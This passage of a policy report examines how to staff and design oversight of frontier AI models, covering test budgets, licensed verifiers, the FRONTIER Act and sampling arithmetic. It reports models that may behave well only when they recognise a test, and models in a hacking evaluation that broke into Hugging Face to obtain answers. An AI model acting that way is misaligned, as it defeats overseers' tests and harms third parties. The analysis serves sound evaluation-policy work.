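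That calculation is fairly optimistic because it assumes that the model recognises each test independently. If all the tests share a feature that identifies them as tests, the model may behave well every time, and more tests of the same kind won't reveal the problem. In the detection formula used earlier, λ would then be zero, even for a second team that used similar scenarios.

The problem is worst for tests of how a model behaves when it has a choice, such as whether to deceive a user or break a rule to reach a goal. Tests of safeguards are less affected. If a red team gets dangerous instructions out of a model, it has shown that the safeguard can fail, whether or not the model recognised the test. The effect on tests of ability is intermediate. A successful cyberattack proves that the model can carry one out, but a failure could mean that the model lacks the ability or didn't use it.

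The Hugging Face intrusion shows that a test can reveal something its designers weren't looking for. OpenAI had asked the models to carry out cyberattacks and was measuring their success on a set of hacking problems. The models went to extreme lengths to get a good score, breaking into another company to get the answers. They don't appear to have been hiding their behaviour from testers, but the score alone would not have shown the break-in, so someone had to examine what the models did.

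Testing a frontier model takes time and skill. An evaluator may have to read long records of the model's actions, or build a test environment realistic enough that the model treats it as ordinary use. A larger technical staff could do more of both. But realistic tests also depend on information that only the developer may have, such as how customers use the model and which test questions were in its training data. Without that information, even an experienced team might not be able to tell whether a model passed because it was safe or because it recognised the test.

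## What the evidence implies for the staffing and design of frontier-model oversight

Evaluators of frontier models need time, skill and information, and proposals for reform differ mainly in which of these they would supply. Some would give government test bodies more money or let them pay higher salaries. Others would license private auditors, rely more on developers' own tests or use AI for part of the work. There is also a case for giving the test bodies more authority before more staff, since their findings are of little use if nobody has to act on them. No government has measured how any of these changes affects missed failures in AI models, so much of the evidence has to come from other industries.

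### Larger budgets and more technical staff

In May 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that CAISSI would need at least $84 million a year to do everything the government has asked of it. A "limited" centre, which would run basic evaluations and skip many secondary tasks, would cost $26 million. The institute argued for the funding on the grounds that the government was unprepared when new models from Anthropic and OpenAI proved able to carry out large cyberattacks largely on their own. The White House had to improvise a task force, and the agency that protects critical infrastructure still lacked access to one of the models weeks later.

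To reach both figures, the institute sorted the tasks that the administration's AI Action Plan and the commerce secretary had given the centre into four areas and estimated the staff each would need. It assumed each person would cost about $350,000 a year, based on a salary of $195,200 multiplied by 1.8 to cover an agency's other running costs. It then added support staff, 10 percent for overheads, and a further 18 percent for contractors and computing. On these assumptions, $84 million would pay for about 185 people and $26 million for about 57. The institute also spoke to evaluation organisations and compared its estimates with staffing at bodies such as the British institute.

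The budgets are therefore based on workload and checked against peers, but workload here means assigned duties, not the number of models or tests. They can't be used to estimate how many more faults the larger centre would find. Much of the money would also go to work other than finding faults. Of the $84 million, $13.7 million would go to running evaluations and monitoring AI progress, and $10.2 million to sharing findings, shaping international standards and working with industry.

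The largest item, at $24.6 million, is developing evaluations and standards. The Institute for Progress expects most tests to last for years, freeing the engineers who built them for other work. This seems optimistic. In October 2026, Scale AI, which builds tests and training data, released a chemistry test it had developed with CAISSI. Scale's policy head said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning that they learn the test without gaining the ability it is supposed to measure. Keeping the questions secret helps, but a test can still become too easy. A centre will probably need test builders permanently.

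The institute also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to AI evaluation as Britain does. That comparison is weak because testing a model takes no longer in a country with a bigger budget.

Other American figures come with less explanation. The president's fiscal 2027 budget requests $27 million, close to the limited version. Representative Jay Obernolte, who has sponsored several of the main AI bills, has said the centre probably needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Sexton (2026) calls for at least that much in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way.

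In Europe, the organisation Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. Christoph reports that Pour Demain found the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate for the enforcement ahead, but does not explain how the 160 was calculated, so it is unclear whether the figure reflects workload or a comparison with other regulators. The AI Office's own plan in late 2025 linked staff to particular duties more clearly. *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the office wanted 53 more people to centralise enforcement of the AI Act and run a regulatory sandbox, where companies try out systems under supervision, though many of these staff might never test a frontier model.

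The safety unit has just over 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Reaching 160 by the end of 2030 would require a net gain of about 30 people a year. If 15 percent of the unit's staff left each year, the office would have to hire about 180 people for the unit to grow by 120.

Evidence from other regulators supports a larger US centre more strongly than any particular number of staff. Losing hours or staff harmed patent examination and savings-bank supervision, but extra staff at NHTSA and extra audits at Boeing brought little visible improvement. A test body should first hire people who can find kinds of faults that its current staff cannot.

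### Pay, fast hiring and moves between laboratories and government

Supporters of better pay argue that government can't otherwise compete for a small group of people. In *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, written in the office's first months, Petropoulos and Reddel pointed out that a suitable scientific adviser could earn a six- or seven-figure salary at an AI company. In less than three months, the British institute had hired people with more than 50 years of combined experience at frontier laboratories, whereas the EU office still had no head for its safety unit after 100 days.

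Pay was only one difference between the British institute and the EU AI Office. Ministers had freed the institute from much of the usual civil-service procedure, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, compared it to a start-up within government, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The institute began with £100 million, more than twice the EU office's €46.5 million. At least two people left the EU office for the institute in 2025. Because the institute had both more money and simpler hiring, its success doesn't show how much either would achieve alone.

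Longer tenure can be valued roughly with an example. Suppose a centre has 40 testers, and each finds half as much in the first year as in later ones. If everyone stays two years, half the team is always in its first year, and the 40 do the work of 30 experienced testers. If everyone stays four years, they do the work of 35. To match that with two-year staff, the centre would need about seven more people, who would cost $2.3 million a year based on the Institute for Progress's figure. It could instead spend up to $58,000 more a year on each of the 40 to keep them for four years and still save money.

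This calculation assumes that experience keeps its value, which may not be true in AI. Among FDA drug-factory investigators, inspections from the previous year made a difference, but those from the year before that generally didn't. Someone who left a frontier laboratory three years ago may know less about current training methods than a new arrival. A core of long-serving staff who remember earlier models and failures, joined by people on one- or two-year secondments, would probably work better than either group alone.

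US agencies can already borrow staff from other agencies, universities and non-profits. A bill called the EPIC Act would create a foundation to support the centre's parent agency, NIST, including through large fellowship programmes. The Institute for Progress favours the bill partly because the foundation could take money from industry as well as philanthropies. Industry money is a drawback for fellows who test models. In the Gujarat audit trial, the same audit firms reported more truthfully when the plants they audited no longer chose and paid them, so AI developers shouldn't pay the people who examine their products, even indirectly.

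Rules on moves between laboratories and government involve a similar trade-off. A tester who hopes to join a developer next year has a reason to go easy on it, and one who has just left may hold its shares or trust former colleagues too readily. A long ban on such moves would remove much of the conflict, but it would deter many of the best candidates, because most of the expertise is inside the companies. A narrower rule could require recruits to sell their shares and stay out of tests of their former employer's models for two years. In a small team, this would exclude the best-informed person from the tests where inside knowledge would help most. A body can manage this only if it recruits from several laboratories rather than mostly from one.

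### Licensed private auditors

Another proposal would have the government license private examiners, called independent verification organisations, and require the largest developers to hire one. Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan included the idea in their draft Great American AI Act in June 2026. Fathom, a group that promotes it, argues that AI changes too fast for fixed rules and that competing verifiers would keep improving their methods. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares the work to an independent crash test rather than an audit of a company's paperwork. Another argument, published in Fortune (2026), is that trusted verification would let insurers price the risks of frontier models, which they struggle to do now.

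The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a narrower bill that the same two sponsors introduced in July, sets out how this would work:

1. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security licenses verifiers after examining their methods, their staff's qualifications and their independence from the industry.
2. Each "very large" developer hires a licensed verifier. These are companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years.
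3. The verifier gets access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and reports at least every six months to the government and the developer simultaneously.
4. The developer has 14 days to say what it will fix, and the verifier then has a week to say whether that is enough.
5. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can suspend or restrict the model.

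The assessments would cover models a developer uses internally as well as those it releases. That would fill an important gap, because one of the models that broke into Hugging Face was a prototype OpenAI never planned to release.

The main objection is that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers. The bill requires licensed verifiers to be independent of the AI industry but leaves the details of the conflict-of-interest rules to later regulations. For a separate annual audit of whether a developer follows its own safety framework, the bill forbids payment that depends on the result. That ban would stop the crudest form of influence, but a strict verifier could still expect to lose its next contract. Sexton warns that verifiers could become rubber stamps. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* notes that many existing assessors are small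 enough to depend financially on the companies they assess.

The bill requires the under secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if models it has verified turn out to be unacceptably risky, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't carry out. Like the economic model in which private regulators lose their payment when they miss unsafe behaviour, this rule depends on someone in government discovering the miss. It could also produce false alarms, since a verifier can protect its licence by listing every conceivable deficiency. It is hard to predict whether this incentive to over-report would outweigh the pressure from developers to under-report.

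A licensed verifier would be immune from claims over catastrophic harm caused by a model it had assessed, except for wilful misconduct that led to death or serious injury, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, small organisations might refuse the work, because one lawsuit could bankrupt them. But with this much protection, the system would have to rely almost entirely on the threat of losing the licence to keep verifiers careful.

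The bill would let the under secretary order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" verifiers' earlier findings, which is the closest it comes to Gujarat's back-checks. It doesn't require a fixed share of assessments to be repeated, or a different organisation to repeat them. Congress could add both requirements, along with random assignment and a common fund that developers pay into. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on the verifiers' capacity and independence, but it would not retest models.

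The bill's standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and even good back-checks cannot settle that by repeating tests. The government would do better to check the factual findings, such as whether a safeguard stopped a particular attack, and treat the overall verdict as an opinion.

Even with licensed verifiers, the government would need technical staff to judge applicants' methods, read the six-monthly reports and notice what is missing. The FAA's small office overseeing Boeing relied on delegates whose most important doubts never reached it. Verifiers may also be hard to find. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, described the field of third-party assessors as still young, with few organisations.

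### Developers' own tests, with samples by the regulator

A cheaper option is to let developers do most of the testing and have public evaluators repeat part of it. Developers have the computing power, the internal versions of their models and the people who know how a model was trained. Critics object that a company racing to release a product shouldn't also decide whether it is safe. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* contrasts AI with medicines, which go through clinical trials under a framework the FDA sets. But drug companies run those trials themselves, so the comparison supports having a regulator set the rules and examine the data more than it supports taking tests away from developers.

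A modest sample can catch a company that often misreports. Suppose a developer submits 60 test results for each model, of which three are wrong. If evaluators repeat 12 of the 60, chosen at random, they have about a 50 percent chance of picking at least one of the three. The chance rises to 93 percent over four such models. If only one result is wrong, the chance is 20 percent per model. Evaluators can improve on this by choosing the tests that matter most, but they should keep part of the sample random so that a developer can't predict what they will repeat.

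For evaluators to check a developer's results by repeating a sample of them, the developer must submit the results before it learns which ones will be repeated. It must also keep the exact version it tested, with the same safeguards and tools. The FRONTIER Act would make it illegal for developers to knowingly give false information in the reports they publish with new models, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. If the repeated tests revealed a false statement in such a report, the developer could be penalized unless it had made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

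Repeating a developer's tests can't reveal a danger that the developer never tested for. Boeing's safety assessment of the 737 MAX assumed that pilots would react quickly, and anyone who repeated its calculations with the same assumption would have got the same answer. Public evaluators should therefore spend some of their time on tests of their own. They could shift more time to new tests if the repeated ones nearly always match the developer's results.

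### AI evaluators in place of staff hours

AI can already do much of the repetitive work. Scale AI has run the 600-question chemistry test it built with CAISSI on about 30 models, producing about 18,000 answers. A chemist who took five minutes to mark each one would need 1,500 hours. The British institute's red team automates many of its attacks, and Hugging Face used AI to analyse the July break-in.

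People still have to decide what a score means. In the chemistry test, models often answered a question even when they had recognised that the information could be used for harm. A program can count those answers, but a chemist has to judge which ones would have helped someone make a weapon. According to FedScoop, experts selected the questions and evaluators with doctorates reviewed them. Even with automation, the test took time to produce. Scale and the centre announced their partnership in February 2025, 20 months before the test came out, though they may have spent only part of that time on it.

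The Institute for Progress describes other work that evaluators must do besides scoring a model. They have to try different tools and instructions to find out the most it can do. They also read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to see whether it found an answer by brute force, or failed only because the question was faulty. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) makes the more basic point that it is notoriously hard to build evaluations that measure what assessors want to measure. Running a poor test thousands of times does not make it measure the right thing.

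AI can help with the reading too, but someone has to know how much it misses. Suppose 20 out of 10,000 records of a model's actions contain dangerous behaviour, and an AI screener catches 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 2 percent of the harmless ones. People then have 218 records to read instead of 10,000. At ten minutes each, that takes 36 hours instead of nearly 1,700, but the screener misses two dangerous records.

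Reading a random sample of the unflagged records is a poor way to find the two dangerous ones that the screener missed, because even a sample of 500 would have only a 10 percent chance of including either. Planting known examples works better. If staff add 100 dangerous records and the screener flags 90, its true catch rate for that kind of behaviour is probably between 82 and 95 percent. Staff can learn little from this test about behaviour that nobody thought to plant.

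In the detection formula, automation adds many cheap hours, but these help only with faults the system has some chance of recognising. If the screener comes from the developer of the model under test, it may share that model's blind spots, and the developer may know how to get past it. A test body should therefore use screeners from more than one company. It should also expect to move staff from marking answers to designing tests and investigating odd results, and to reduce headcount by less than the hours alone suggest.

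### Authority, access and publication before headcount

In July 2026 Transformer argued that CAISSI had strong technical staff but that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies was legally obliged to listen to them. It gave the example of the export-control order against Anthropic's Fable model in June. The government acted after another company found a way around the model's safeguards and alerted officials who had not been involved in earlier safety evaluations. It later lifted the restrictions without explaining why. A larger centre might have made no difference if the government and companies could still ignore it.

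Evidence from other regulators gives this argument considerable support. In Gujarat, doubling inspections achieved little, partly because most of the plants that received extra visits faced no serious penalty. The FAA had all the power it needed over the 737 MAX but missed the danger because important information never reached the right people. So access to information probably matters even more than the power to block a product, at least for finding faults.

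The British institute is a partial counterexample. It has no power over developers, but it can take its findings to others in government. Its chief technology officer is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and it works with the national cybersecurity centre. Such informal influence can work well, but it depends on who holds the posts. CAISI lost much of its informal influence within a few months, and in May the Commerce Department removed a web page about CAISI's testing agreements without explanation.

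The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) similarly argues that OpenAI's proposals for federal rules are a sequence, although they read like a list, since requirements such as third-party audits and severe-risk evaluations depend on other things being in place first. For a test body, a sensible first step would be a legal right to see the models and records it asks for. A named official could then be required to answer its findings in writing, with publication after a fixed delay so that developers have time to fix faults. Recruitment should start at the same time, because good evaluators take a long time to find.

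Several American bills would supply parts of this:

| Bill | Main changes | Latest recorded step |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Puts CAISSI into law, authorises $20 million and orders a study of moving it out of NIST | House Science Committee advanced it on 25 June 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Authorises $100 million for the centre; licenses private verifiers | Discussion draft, June 2026; not introduced as of July |
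| FRONTIER Act | Licensed verifiers, incident reports and emergency orders | Introduced on 23 July 2026 and referred to two House committees |
| EPIC Act | A foundation to support NIST | Reintroduced in the current Congress; not passed as of May 2026 |
| Senate draft on unsafe models | A duty of care and a power to block models | Under negotiation in September 2026 |

The first of these has advanced furthest, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its $20 million is the most that House rules allowed, according to Transformer, and only about a third more than the centre has now. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action on that bill after its referral to committee. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that one of the bill's sponsors wanted a committee vote in September and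 new rules on containing models during tests.

By 17 September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In November, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, formed a caucus to promote AI safety legislation (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). Any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to start again.

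The FRONTIER Act would give regulators more authority than the other bills introduced, but it has gaps. As Sexton points out, it doesn't require anyone to decide before release whether a model is safe enough. Its 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents starts only when the developer has reason to believe one has occurred. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face break-in a day after realising it was involved, so the deadline would not have made it disclose sooner.

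The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on frontier developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. State attorneys general could still receive reports and sue under the federal law, but states could not make up for an understaffed federal office by setting up stricter audit systems.

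### A staffing calculation for a new body

None of the published budgets starts from the number of tests to be done. A new body could start with that number and add up four kinds of work. The figures below are hypothetical.

| Work | Illustrative assumption | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | 20 models × 15 tests × 100 hours | 30,000 |
| Back-checks | A second team repeats a fifth of the tests | 6,000 |
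| Building tests | 10 new or rebuilt tests × 900 hours | 9,000 |
| Incident reserve | 6 incidents × 500 hours | 3,000 |
| Total | | 48,000 |

If each person has 1,300 hours a year left after leave, training and meetings, the work needs 37 experienced people. If a quarter of the staff are in their first year and do half as much work, it needs 42. Adding one support post for every eight technical posts brings the total to about 47, which would cost around $21 million a year under the Institute for Progress's assumptions.

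The hours per test matter most, and the body should set them according to the miss rate it is willing to accept. With a λ of 0.01, the value used for an experienced reviewer in the earlier examples, a 100-hour test misses 37 percent of the faults it is designed to find. Cutting the miss rate to 10 percent takes 230 hours, which would raise the technical staff from 42 to 83. If AI tools cut the staff time per test to 50 hours without raising the miss rate, 26 or 27 would be enough. A body can estimate its own λ by recording how long testers take to find each fault and by planting faults of its own.

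Annual totals also don't show the busiest weeks. In this example, each model needs 1,500 hours of first-round testing. The 42 technical staff could test two models with time to spare within the 30 days that the June 2026 executive order allows. If four developers submitted models in the same month, the staff could do only about two-thirds of the tests, even if they did no other work. The body would need staff it could borrow at short notice, or a rule for which tests to drop, so that a rushed team doesn't just drop the slowest ones.

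Without hours reserved for incidents, every serious incident takes testers away from the next model. The reserve will look wasteful in a quiet year, but staff can use quiet periods to rebuild old tests or repeat more of their colleagues' work.

### Delay, false alarms and competition for the same people

Every extra check can delay a useful product. Sexton notes that frontier models come out every few months, while a decision by an agency like the FDA can take years. A delay can also reduce safety if a new model would have helped defenders find and fix weaknesses in their software. Sexton suggests letting trusted operators of critical infrastructure get access first and putting time limits on any decision to block a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional emergency order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the commerce secretary made a new finding of danger.

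More tests produce more false alarms. If each of 15 tests has a 2 percent chance of failing a safe model, 26 percent of safe models will fail at least one. Having a second team confirm a failure before anyone blocks a release would cut that to less than 1 percent, if the two teams' mistakes were independent. But the second team will sometimes fail to reproduce a real fault. If it confirms 80 percent of them, a fifth of the dangerous faults the first team found would no longer stop a release. It would be safer to use the second check only for decisions to block a model, and to tell the developer about the first result straight away.

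The hardest effect of new hiring to measure is the loss of staff from other safety work. CAISSI, the AI Office, private verifiers and the developers' own safety teams would all recruit from the same small field. When an evaluator moves from Brussels to London, British staffing rises but the number of evaluators worldwide stays the same. If half of 100 new government testers came from other safety work, the net gain would be at most 50, and it could be less if those who moved had been catching faults earlier, inside the companies.

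Governments can enlarge the pool of examiners by training people from related fields, such as software security, chemistry and the study of human error. This takes longer than hiring from an AI laboratory, and the recruits need more supervision at first, but they would think differently from the engineers whose work they check.
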